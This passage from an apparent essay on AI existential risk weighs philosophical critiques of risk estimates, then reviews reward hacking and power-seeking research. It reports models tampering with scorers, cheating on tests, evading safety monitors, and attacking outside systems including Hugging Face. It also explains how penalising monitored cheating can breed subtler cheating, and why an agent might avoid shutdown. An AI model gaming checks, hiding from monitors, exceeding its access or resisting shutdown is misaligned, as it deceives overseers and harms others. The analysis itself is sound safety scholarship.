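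So the two claims can both be true. Suppose a cotton mill sets a town's working hours, rents and school timetable, and its boiler may also be about to burst. A resident can object to the mill's hold on the town, and an inspector can condemn the boiler, without either refuting the other. If the owners skip inspections to keep production up, what the resident objects to even helps explain what the inspector found.

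Heystee's point about values is harder to set aside. Suppose engineers succeed and AI systems do exactly what people want. If the pursuit of efficiency has shaped those wants, the systems will still serve them, and the result won't count as a catastrophe in Carlsmith's chain. So a low figure for AI catastrophe wouldn't answer Heystee. That doesn't make Carlsmith's 5 per cent wrong, because he was estimating the chance of something else.

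In *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, Azaïs also starts from Ellul, but he is much less willing to defer to the experts. He discusses a March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month halt to AI research, and a one-sentence statement from that May that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Azaïs thinks it is new for the people developing a technology to say that it might destroy humanity, but he complains that they treat the danger as something that may follow from AI and that people will then have to mitigate. He thinks the danger is there from the beginning, in the attempt to translate human reasoning, speech and decision into tasks for a computer. In his view, people who live among such systems come to behave like machines.

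Azaïs thinks stories about robots help to hide this. Ellul had argued that frightening science fiction reassures people, because the technology they live with looks nothing like the monsters and so seems acceptable. He also warned readers not to look for technology's independence in an "uprising of the robots". Azaïs thinks the fear of superintelligence places that independence in the future and makes it seem supernatural, so that nobody feels able to do anything about it. He also sees a contradiction in AI alignment work, since engineers make systems more autonomous and then surround them with rules.

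This seems to misdescribe the AI risk argument in two ways. First, Azaïs connects the feared machine with consciousness, which he thinks belongs to myth. Carlsmith's definition requires planning and a working model of power, and a system could have both without being conscious. Second, the distinction between inherent and after-the-fact danger doesn't fit Carlsmith's argument well, because Carlsmith derives the danger from what a system can do and what it is trying to do, and both are in place before any accident.

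Azaïs has a stronger argument about the decision to build. Carlsmith forecasts that decision in his premises about feasibility and incentives, so a reader who thinks people should refuse to build such systems will find their own choice treated as someone else's prediction. Azaïs thinks AI raises questions of choice and responsibility more sharply than Ellul had led us to believe. But he also writes that it hardly matters whether the fear of AI is sincere, self-interested or secretly a hope. That may be true for a study of myths, but anyone deciding what to do about AI needs to know whether the fear is justified, which doesn't depend on whether it is sincere.

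### Calculation and the technological outlook

Heidegger worried that people would come to see everything, including themselves, as stock for further use. Some writing on existential risk reads like an example of this. Bostrom wants to maximise the chances that humanity will reach "technological maturity", and his definition of an existential catastrophe includes permanently failing to fulfil our potential. The philosopher Torres defined an existential risk as one that would stop us "exploiting a large portion of our cosmic endowment of negentropy", roughly the usable energy in the universe. On this definition, the stars are a supply of energy, much as Heidegger thought the Rhine had become for engineers.

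In *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, a Cambridge dissertation, Hecker (2018) reads existential risk research through Heidegger and two other post-war authors, the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the philosopher Günther Anders. He argues that the field turns the future into a "technological optimisation problem". On his account, researchers use the range of technological possibilities as their benchmark for picturing possible futures. They therefore make large assumptions about human agency and value, but in the practical language of risk management, where few people examine them.

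Hecker thinks this also explains why researchers in the field believe it is so new. Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees have both written that very few serious thinkers have studied these dangers. Hecker replies that this is true only by the field's own practical standards, because philosophers and political theorists have long discussed the underlying questions about technology and human agency. He thinks the research would benefit from these older debates and makes them look more relevant.

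In *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) object to the word "existential", complaining in the chapter *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* that nobody in the field asks what it means. For philosophers such as Søren Kierkegaard and Simone de Beauvoir, human existence is precarious and comes with no guarantees, and people make sense of their lives under that condition. Schuster and Woods say that Bostrom wants to protect humanity from risk by replacing this precarious life with a more reliable and calculated kind, and that doing so would end what made it human.

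In another chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods also object to Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk. It counts only disasters that are both global and terminal, so it excludes genocide as a local event. In a later paper, Bostrom printed a graph of world population with a caption saying that the Spanish flu, two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". He also complained that one database held 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. When Schuster and Woods ran a similar search in March 2020, they found 100 papers on human extinction, 2,103 on dung beetles and 7,166 on genocide. Whether a danger looks neglected depends partly on which events count as examples of it, and nobody can settle that by calculating.

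Another of Schuster and Woods's complaints points in the opposite direction. In 2002, Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly end, from most to least probable. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, superintelligence fourth and runaway global warming last, but gave no calculations. Schuster and Woods call this a "rhetoric of probability". The criticism is fair, but the obvious remedy is to calculate more carefully, or at least to show the steps as Carlsmith did. They don't reject that remedy, writing that we should be able to use calculation to assess existential risks while still criticising the reliance on statistical models. They also admit that existential philosophy alone won't stop a catastrophe.

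That concession seems right. An actuary might think of drivers only as a source of expected claims. Heidegger would have said that she fails to see them as people, but she could still be right about how many will crash next year. To show that her forecast is wrong, a critic has to find a false assumption, a bad inference or something she left out. Enframing applies equally to her good estimates and her bad ones, so critics can't use the concept to distinguish a sound forecast from a careless one, just as they can't use it to distinguish electricity from atom bombs.

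Burton comes closer to naming something the calculations leave out. He borrows from Alfred North Whitehead, the British mathematician and philosopher, who held that every thing is the outcome of a process and can't be understood apart from it. To prevent an asteroid from hitting the Earth, for example, people need to study its path beforehand. Burton worries that sorting catastrophes into types and giving each a probability encourages people to think of them as isolated events that either happen or don't. They may then overlook how a catastrophe develops and how its probability changes along the way.

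Burton's main example is again the ozone layer. Bostrom cited its thinning as a disaster humanity could endure. Burton replies that we can say this only because people acted. Without the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controlled the chemicals, the thinning might have continued until nobody could survive it. The endurable disaster and the terminal one were stages of a single process, though the classification puts them in opposing categories.

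Burton thinks the division also distorts priorities. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, because only extinction rules out all future generations. Bostrom used this reasoning to suggest that even a tiny reduction in existential risk might be worth more than saving a billion lives. Burton doesn't deny that extinction would be much worse, but he doubts that people will often have to choose between preventing it and preventing lesser harms. Terrorists who misuse a future weapon may be reacting to earlier wars, poverty or injustice. Work on those problems would then also reduce existential risk, and it could win the support of people who already campaign on them.

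Burton expects the reply that we can use probabilities to judge how likely a catastrophe is and study the process when we want to prevent it. He answers that people couldn't keep the two apart for long, because much of our thinking runs on unconscious habit. But probabilities can describe the very connection he cares about. Let *E* be an existential catastrophe and *G* a lesser global disaster that might lead to it. Then

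P(*E*) = P(*E* | *G*) × P(*G*) + P(*E* | no *G*) × P(no *G*).

Suppose, for illustration, that the lesser disaster has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and that the existential catastrophe has a 5 per cent chance if it does and a 0.5 per cent chance if it doesn't. The total chance of existential catastrophe is then 1.4 per cent. Halving the chance of the lesser disaster reduces that total by about a third, to 0.95 per cent, without any work aimed specifically at preventing extinction. This connection is hard to see in Bostrom's table of types, but it can be written explicitly as a conditional probability.

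Carlsmith's chain has this structure too, since it includes a trillion dollars of damage as a step before full disempowerment. Burton's criticism therefore applies less to the chain than to quoting the 5 per cent without the premises. Someone who hears only that figure doesn't learn how the catastrophe would happen or what might interrupt it.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that risk analysts write and refine detailed stories of catastrophe, then estimate the likelihood and damage of each, as an insurance underwriter would. Its starting point is that analysts can't give a probability to a danger nobody has thought of, and that people tend to infer future dangers only from past ones. *Democratising Risk* is more critical of the field. It warns of "response risk", the possibility that researchers will recommend measures that do more harm than good, and calls for them to state their moral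 and factual assumptions, learn from risk assessment in other fields and open their judgements to democratic control. Heidegger would probably have regarded both proposals as further examples of the calculative thinking he criticised. But both address faults that his critique does not, such as missing scenarios and undeclared assumptions.

### When everything is at stake

Jonas studied with Heidegger but wanted an ethics that could guide action. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), he argues that modern technology has given people the power to affect the distant future without the knowledge to predict it. He therefore proposes that when a decision could be catastrophic, the bad prognosis should take priority over the good one. If one serious forecast for a project is disaster and another is great benefits, people should act as though the first were true.

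Jonas gives several reasons. Evolution works in small steps, so it can tolerate many mistakes, whereas large technological projects take big steps quickly and leave little time to correct mistakes. Technological developments also gather momentum, so people may choose the first step freely and then find that later ones are forced on them, which is close to Ellul's self-augmentation. And humanity already has something of immense value to lose, including the ability to judge what would count as an improvement.

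These reasons rest on an argument about gambling. Almost every action puts other people's interests at some risk, so Jonas can't forbid all such risks. But he does forbid staking the existence of humanity, or its essential character, on any action. He allows a statesman to risk a nation's survival in war to prevent its destruction, but not for the sake of a better future, because he thinks people can live without the highest good but not with the greatest evil.

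A comparison with ordinary expected-value reasoning brings out how strict this is. Suppose a project has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L* and otherwise brings a gain *G*. On expected value, it is worth doing when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*.

If *p* is 5 per cent, the gain only has to exceed a nineteenth of the loss. A developer who expected AI to cure most diseases might think that condition easy to meet. Jonas would reject the project however large *G* was, because in his view nobody has the right to risk that loss for any gain.

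Bostrom also thinks extinction matters enormously, but he weighs it in an expected-value calculation. On one of his estimates, at least 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten million would save a billion lives in expectation. This makes him very cautious about extinction, but the same calculation gives enormous value to a successful technological future. Schuster and Woods report that he considers superintelligence too promising not to develop. Jonas's rule would not allow that reasoning, because missing a splendid future is not the same as destroying the people who might have had it.

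We can't capture the rule by making the loss infinite. If *L* is infinite, a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and a one-in-a-billion chance both have an infinite expected loss, so we can't use expected loss to choose between them. Turner (2021), in *Damn Lies and Statistics*, makes a related point about Pascal's wager, the argument that a chance of eternal life is worth any finite stake. Turner thinks Pascal knew that betting odds, which compare quantities, couldn't handle infinity. So Jonas has good reason to state a prohibition instead of putting a bigger number into the same formula.

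But a prohibition is a clear guide only when all the danger is on one side. Suppose one person argues that advanced AI might cause human extinction, and another that without it we won't be able to stop an engineered pandemic that would do the same. Both are bad prognoses, and Jonas's distinction between preventing the worst and seeking the best doesn't help us choose between them, because both speakers are trying to prevent the worst. The natural next step is to ask which catastrophe is more likely and which policy reduces the total danger more, and that brings back probabilities, at least as a way of ranking the two.

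Idle forecasts are a further difficulty for Jonas's rule. Bostrom's 2002 list includes the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that will be shut down. Few forecasts could be worse, but nobody would want to halt a vaccine programme because it might lead to a shutdown. Jonas saw part of this problem. He thought that merely imagining a possible disaster could teach us what we value, but he accepted that political decisions needed something more. His rule is a way to choose between serious forecasts, and it doesn't include a test for which forecasts are serious.

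The French philosopher Dupuy takes up Jonas's concern in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002; roughly, "for an enlightened doomsaying"). He thinks the main obstacle to preventing catastrophes is that people don't believe what they already know. He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that war had seemed to him both probable and impossible before it broke out in 1914. Once it was declared, Bergson was surprised by how easily it took its place among ordinary events. Better estimates wouldn't have helped someone in that state of mind, because he already thought the war was probable.

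Dupuy blames the usual picture of the future as a tree of branches. A person who hears that catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance can imagine living on one of the other branches, and most people do. He recommends instead what he calls projected time, in which people treat the future as fixed and let their picture of it guide what they do now, so that the expected future and their present actions have to fit together. An ordinary plan works a little like this. A family that has decided to move in June packs because it expects to move, and the move happens because it packed.

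Catastrophe makes the loop paradoxical. If people treat a disaster as certain and therefore prevent it, the disaster was never in their future, and they had no reason to act. Jonas had noticed the social side of this, that a prophet whose warning succeeds will look like a fool. Dupuy's solution is for people to picture a future repellent and credible enough to make them do what would prevent it, unless there is an accident. Because an accident always remains possible, the warning never becomes simply false. He thinks nuclear deterrence worked this way, with each side holding back because both regarded nuclear war as their fate.

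This is a serious criticism of how people hear a figure such as p(doom), whatever its merits as metaphysics. It doesn't show that the figure is wrong or settle whether the figure should change anyone's decision. Dupuy's argument also requires a credible picture of the future, and people can't make a picture credible just by deciding to treat it as fate. During the Cold War, people knew that the missiles existed, who could launch them and what a warhead would do to a city. With AI, even people who take the danger seriously disagree about what to picture. Soares and Carlsmith, for example, disagree about how much warning there will be, which affects how people should prepare.

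## Goal misspecification and reward hacking

Reward hacking is easier to picture than most AI failures because it has already happened many times. In one racing game, an AI-controlled boat earned points by circling to collect power-ups instead of following the track. Its designers wanted it to race well but rewarded it for points, a mismatch called goal misspecification. The boat's circling is an example of reward hacking. The points were a proxy, which is a measure used in place of something harder to state or count.

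### How a proxy comes apart from the goal

A designer usually picks a proxy because it agrees with the real goal in the cases she has seen. Training then samples many behaviours and reinforces the ones that score well. Early on, most changes that raise the score also bring the system closer to the goal. Learning to steer, for example, helps a boat both finish a race and collect points. Once the system has made those improvements, more of the remaining ways to raise the score exploit mistakes in the proxy. Training reinforces these exploits just as strongly because it depends only on the score.

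Suppose an answer's proxy score is its true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error vary equally widely. If you pick an answer that scores 4 points above average, you should expect its true quality to be only 2 points above average, because half of what you selected was luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When quality and error both follow a bell curve, the expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

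Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

With this kind of error, the selected answers are worse than their proxy scores suggest, but a higher score still means a better answer on average because the fraction is always positive. True quality falls only if something else also goes wrong, such as selection favouring answers so unusual that their proxy scores are unrelated to their quality.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea of a risky proxy exact. A policy is a rule for what a system does in each situation. Write S(π) for the proxy reward that a policy π can expect, and T(π) for the true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

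S(π) < S(π′) and T(π) > T(π′).

In words, switching from the first policy to the second raises the score and makes things worse.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If she rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy reward is incomplete but unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher while leaving her worse off. If she rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though she would prefer to have those two rooms cleaned.

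Even the first proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9, so the proxy favours the worse robot. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. With a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

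This theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it concerns only whether some improvement in the score *could* make things worse. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. A robot that fully maximised the attic-and-bedroom reward would clean both rooms, leaving the owner little to complain about. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, proposes a less strict definition. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than the base policy did. In the paper's traffic example, a higher average speed normally means shorter commutes, but a controller can raise average speed and still leave commuters worse off than human drivers would have.

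### A curve for over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how the damage grows. Developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then train a chatbot to give answers that score highly. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a large reward model and called its scores the gold standard. They then trained smaller reward models on those scores as proxies.

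The simplest way to optimise is best-of-*n* selection, in which a program generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this moves the distribution of answers from where it started. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of that divergence, the gold score closely followed

true score = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

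where *a* and *b* depend on the proxy's size and training data. Take *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1. The true score is 0.9 at *d* = 1 and 2.1 at *d* = 3. It peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5, then declines, and at *d* = 10 it is back to zero, so all that selection has achieved nothing. In the experiments, the proxy score kept climbing as the true score fell, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress.

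These values of *a* and *b* are only an illustration. Reaching *d* = 5 by best-of-*n* would take about 200 billion answers to each question. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2. If *b* were 0.25, the peak would come at *d* = 2, after only about 150 answers. They chose the formula using results up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested its prediction at 60,000, where it could have failed.

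Proxies trained on more data produced higher true scores and less over-optimisation, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The true scores of a larger and a smaller chatbot peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger one to over-optimise faster.

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues later found over-optimisation even in some newer training methods that have no separate reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Correcting for answer length, which such systems tend to exploit, didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

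Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a piece that Gao and colleagues lacked, a formula for how much the data matters. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*).

A developer can use the formula to estimate roughly when to stop. Once *K* has passed log *M*, further optimisation has no reliable information to work with and may do harm. Adding data also appears to be a slow remedy. In the idealised model, a developer limited by data who wants to double the gain has to raise *M* to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

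Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula that deals with data, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak reward. It still fitted when noise changed a third of the labels, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. The judge was again a large reward model, and they have yet to test the formula with human preferences.

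### Cheating in current models

Unlike the chatbot in those experiments, recent models do things that a person would call cheating. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, gave OpenAI's o3 a range of programming and AI research tasks. One task was to write a fast program. o3's program looked up the answer the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing.

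METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a collection of tasks. On another collection, RE-Bench, it was more than 43 times as common, which implies about three runs in ten. METR suggests that this is because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder. Both rates may be too low, because each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

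The agent controlling the boat had no concept of a race, but o3's failures don't seem to come from misunderstanding. When METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the fast program matched the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt said the work would help scientists. METR knew of only one human tester who had cheated in a similar way, even though testers were paid for high scores, but people also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

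The model received no reward for its score in these tests. METR explains the cheating as a habit that training had rewarded and that carried over to tasks that looked like training.

By June 2026, cheating had made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol very hard to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the estimate comes from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software, and that the model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

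| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR trusts |

METR doesn't treat any of these figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, but had to base this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. Even when cheating does no damage, it can leave people unsure how capable a system is, and many safety decisions depend on knowing that.

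### Whether cheating spreads

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported evidence that a model that learns to cheat on coding tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, they gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. Models that learned to cheat also became deceptive and committed sabotage.

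Strict instructions not to cheat made this worse. A plausible reason is that a model that cheats anyway is rewarded for disobeying as well as for cheating. Outsiders have had trouble judging how general the result is. The replication project *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* points out that nobody outside Anthropic knows the details of its training environments or has access to Claude's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

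In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 of the company's environments that they knew were hackable. They wanted to see what an ordinary training run might produce if nobody had worked to prevent cheating. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside computer systems to get an answer key, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. It also gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The original model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

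The model behaved well, however, when there was no obvious grader. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training plausibly contributed to recent security incidents. Their caution seems right, because the starting version had less training of every kind, so comparing the two versions can't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of long training. A better comparison would use a model trained for just as long in the same environments with the loopholes closed.

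### The Hugging Face incident

One of the incidents they had in mind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking tasks and some of them attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

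A mistake in the benchmark made many of the agents' tasks impossible to complete as intended. The agents could pass only by fooling the scorer, and they tried to learn how it worked. METR judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by a wish to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says this was also the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning. The agents tried to hide the cheating from the automatic scorer, but they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

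The agents also wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their results. METR understands that OpenAI had never added that check, so much of the agents' effort went into defeating a test that didn't exist. A system may therefore optimise for its own mistaken idea of how people will score it, and a developer who knows exactly how the real scorer works can still fail to predict what the system will do.

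The evidence has limits. The investigators had six days on site and far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A system's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of what drives its behavior. Power-seeking could also explain some of what the agents did, such as obtaining credentials.

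In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an earlier example of this ambiguity. A game-playing agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end. It learned to run to the right, which during training looked the same as pursuing the coin. Højmark and colleagues propose to measure reward-seeking by giving a model contrasting beliefs about what earns reward. If its behaviour follows those beliefs, it is probably seeking reward.

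### When it happens, and what helps

Reward hacking requires a proxy with exploitable mistakes, a process that optimises hard for that proxy, and a system able to find the mistakes. It gets worse when the system can see the scorer, when training has already rewarded cheating, and probably when the system can't do the task honestly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes objectives that judge outcomes from objectives that judge actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. Imitation gives a system less reason to search for strange ways to reach a result. But developers who rely on it give up much of what they hope for, such as a cure for a disease that no human knows how to cure.

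It is less clear that hacking grows with capability. Gao and colleagues found that a larger chatbot over-optimised no more than a smaller one, but both could only produce text for a fixed reward model to score. An agent that can inspect and alter the software around it has many more mistakes to exploit. METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, and GPT-5.6 Sol later set a new high for cheating on METR's tests.

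Several remedies partly help. Developers can stop optimising early, which in experiments by Gao and colleagues had about the same effect as penalising the model for moving too far from the original. They can also correct the proxy as they go. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that its repaired proxies rule out hacking in Laidlaw's sense. This guarantees only that the optimised system does no worse than the policy it started from.

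METR warns that penalising a model when a second, monitoring model catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. It cites OpenAI's finding that such training can make models cheat in subtler ways, and suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then closing them, without punishing the model. Qi and colleagues recommend searching for loopholes before training, monitoring the training runs, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that using it doesn't teach disobedience. Their method is meant to limit the harm from cheating that gets through. They expect hacking to become harder to eliminate as models improve, and say the industry has no general solution.

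### How the mechanism does on the four tests

Reward hacking passes the test of process because removing the loophole, or the training that rewarded its use, would prevent it. It also passes the test of remedy, although the remedies are incomplete. Closing a loophole in a scoring program is the sort of specific change that Feenberg couldn't find in Heidegger.

Reward hacking applies to people as well as AI systems, but not to a bridge or a vaccine, since neither searches for ways to raise a score. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. Economists and engineers know the general pattern as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

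This mechanism resembles one Ellul described. A hospital that shortens consultations to fit in more patients is also optimising a proxy, and Ellul thought whole societies did this with efficiency. But Goodhart's law predicts little trouble where the measure is accurate or the pressure to optimise it is light. Gao and colleagues could also draw a curve showing where the trouble starts, which Ellul did not do.

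The formula did well on exposure to evidence because it could have failed at 60,000 answers. METR's reading of GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to test. METR was reassured that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. But METR also said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If both misbehaviour and its absence can count as signs of danger, the argument starts to resemble Ellul's way of absorbing counterexamples.

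METR can avoid this because it matters how the cheating disappears. If a developer closes the known loopholes and the model then stays honest on new tasks with loopholes that nobody has closed, that would be good evidence against the worry. If the developer has instead penalised whatever a monitor caught, a lack of further alerts is much weaker evidence. But METR says that ordinary pre-release evaluations can't determine which of these has happened, because that would take deep access to a company's internal systems. So the claim can be tested, but for now mostly by the companies themselves.

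### How far this reaches towards severe harm

In 2025, METR described the cheating it had seen as "relatively benign (if annoying)", because it was obvious and usually produced code that plainly didn't work. METR had to invent rather contrived situations in which such behaviour would do serious harm. A year later, agents had attacked a real company, so that description no longer fits every case. Such events still seem to be rare. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. It later found a fourth in a set that the scan had missed. Reward hacking may not explain all four. None of these incidents caused damage close to the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

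Marklund and colleagues agree that most known reward hacking is benign, but they argue mathematically that the harm could become much worse. They consider an agent that knows its environment extremely well and maximises a fixed objective defined over outcomes. Only a few possible outcomes are nearly as good for people as the current world. An agent that behaves at random will hardly disturb that world, because causing large changes takes skill. A very capable agent can reach whichever outcome scores highest, and that outcome will probably be terrible unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people value.

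Their example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before. If it acts at random, it will struggle to get even one change accepted. The danger comes from an agent skilled enough to find whatever state scores best on outages and simulated safety tests. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, similar to the peak in Gao and colleagues' curve.

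The proof concerns an idealised agent, and people can dispute whether its conditions will hold. It assumes a fixed objective, whereas developers revise objectives when they see bad results. Current models are also far from maximising anything so thoroughly. For example, the agents in July wasted days on a check that didn't exist.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. In its June evaluation, METR also said that limited capability currently does more than alignment to keep down the risk of a catastrophic loss of control, and that it expects alignment to matter more as models improve.

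The danger from a reward-seeking system depends greatly on how far into the future it seeks reward. The model that Qi and colleagues trained sought reward only on its current task. Such a system can do real damage during the task, but it has little incentive to keep what it has gained once it has its score. If longer tasks or further training led it to pursue future scores, it would also have an incentive to stop people from correcting it or switching it off.

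## Power-seeking

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that, whatever its final goal, an agent will probably find it useful to stay switched on, keep its options open and acquire money or computing power. For example, a system whose goal is to get a high score, prove theorems or fetch milk tomorrow has a reason to keep running until then. Reward hacking requires a flaw in a particular measure, but power-seeking is supposed to follow from almost any goal. A claim this broad begins to resemble Ellul's claims about technique, with intelligence in the role he gave to efficiency.

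### From basic drives to instrumental convergence

The first well-known statement of the idea is *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He argued that advanced goal-driven systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless designers counteracted this. One of his examples was a chess-playing robot whose only goal is to win. It can't win games while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off.

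In 2012, Bostrom developed these drives into the thesis that agents with many different final goals would pursue similar means. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. On this view, we can predict some of what a superintelligent system will do even though we can't predict its final goal. Even a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would have a reason to take over more matter for computing. People might get in its way, and their bodies contain matter it could use.

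Bostrom's critics reject an inference in his definition, that an agent will pursue power if power would be useful to it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants that being a billionaire might help him, but he still isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take to make it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

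Thorstad adds that an agent that pursues power may not want much of it. Most people want a salary, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Carlsmith's argument depends on the claim that many AI systems will seek so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad calls this claim catastrophic goal pursuit, and he thinks the usual arguments establish only weaker claims.

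### A theorem about keeping options open

The best-known attempt to prove a result about power-seeking is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by the AI researcher Alexander Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), which appeared at a conference in 2021. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and always acts optimally for those rewards. They ask which actions are best under most ways of assigning rewards to the states.

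A small example shows how this works. An agent has two buttons. The left button puts it in outcome A for good. The right button lets it choose later between outcomes B, C and D, and it then stays in the one it chose. Draw a reward for each outcome independently from one continuous distribution. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the right button is optimal for

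3/4

of the draws. With *n* outcomes behind the right button, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99 per cent for a hundred outcomes. If A is being switched off, most reward draws give the agent a reason to avoid the off switch, although none of the rewards has anything to do with survival.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average best of *k* draws is *k*/(*k* + 1). An agent that has pressed the left button has power 1/2, because it must take whatever reward A carries. After the right button it has power 3/4. (This happens to match the share of draws, but it measures something else.)

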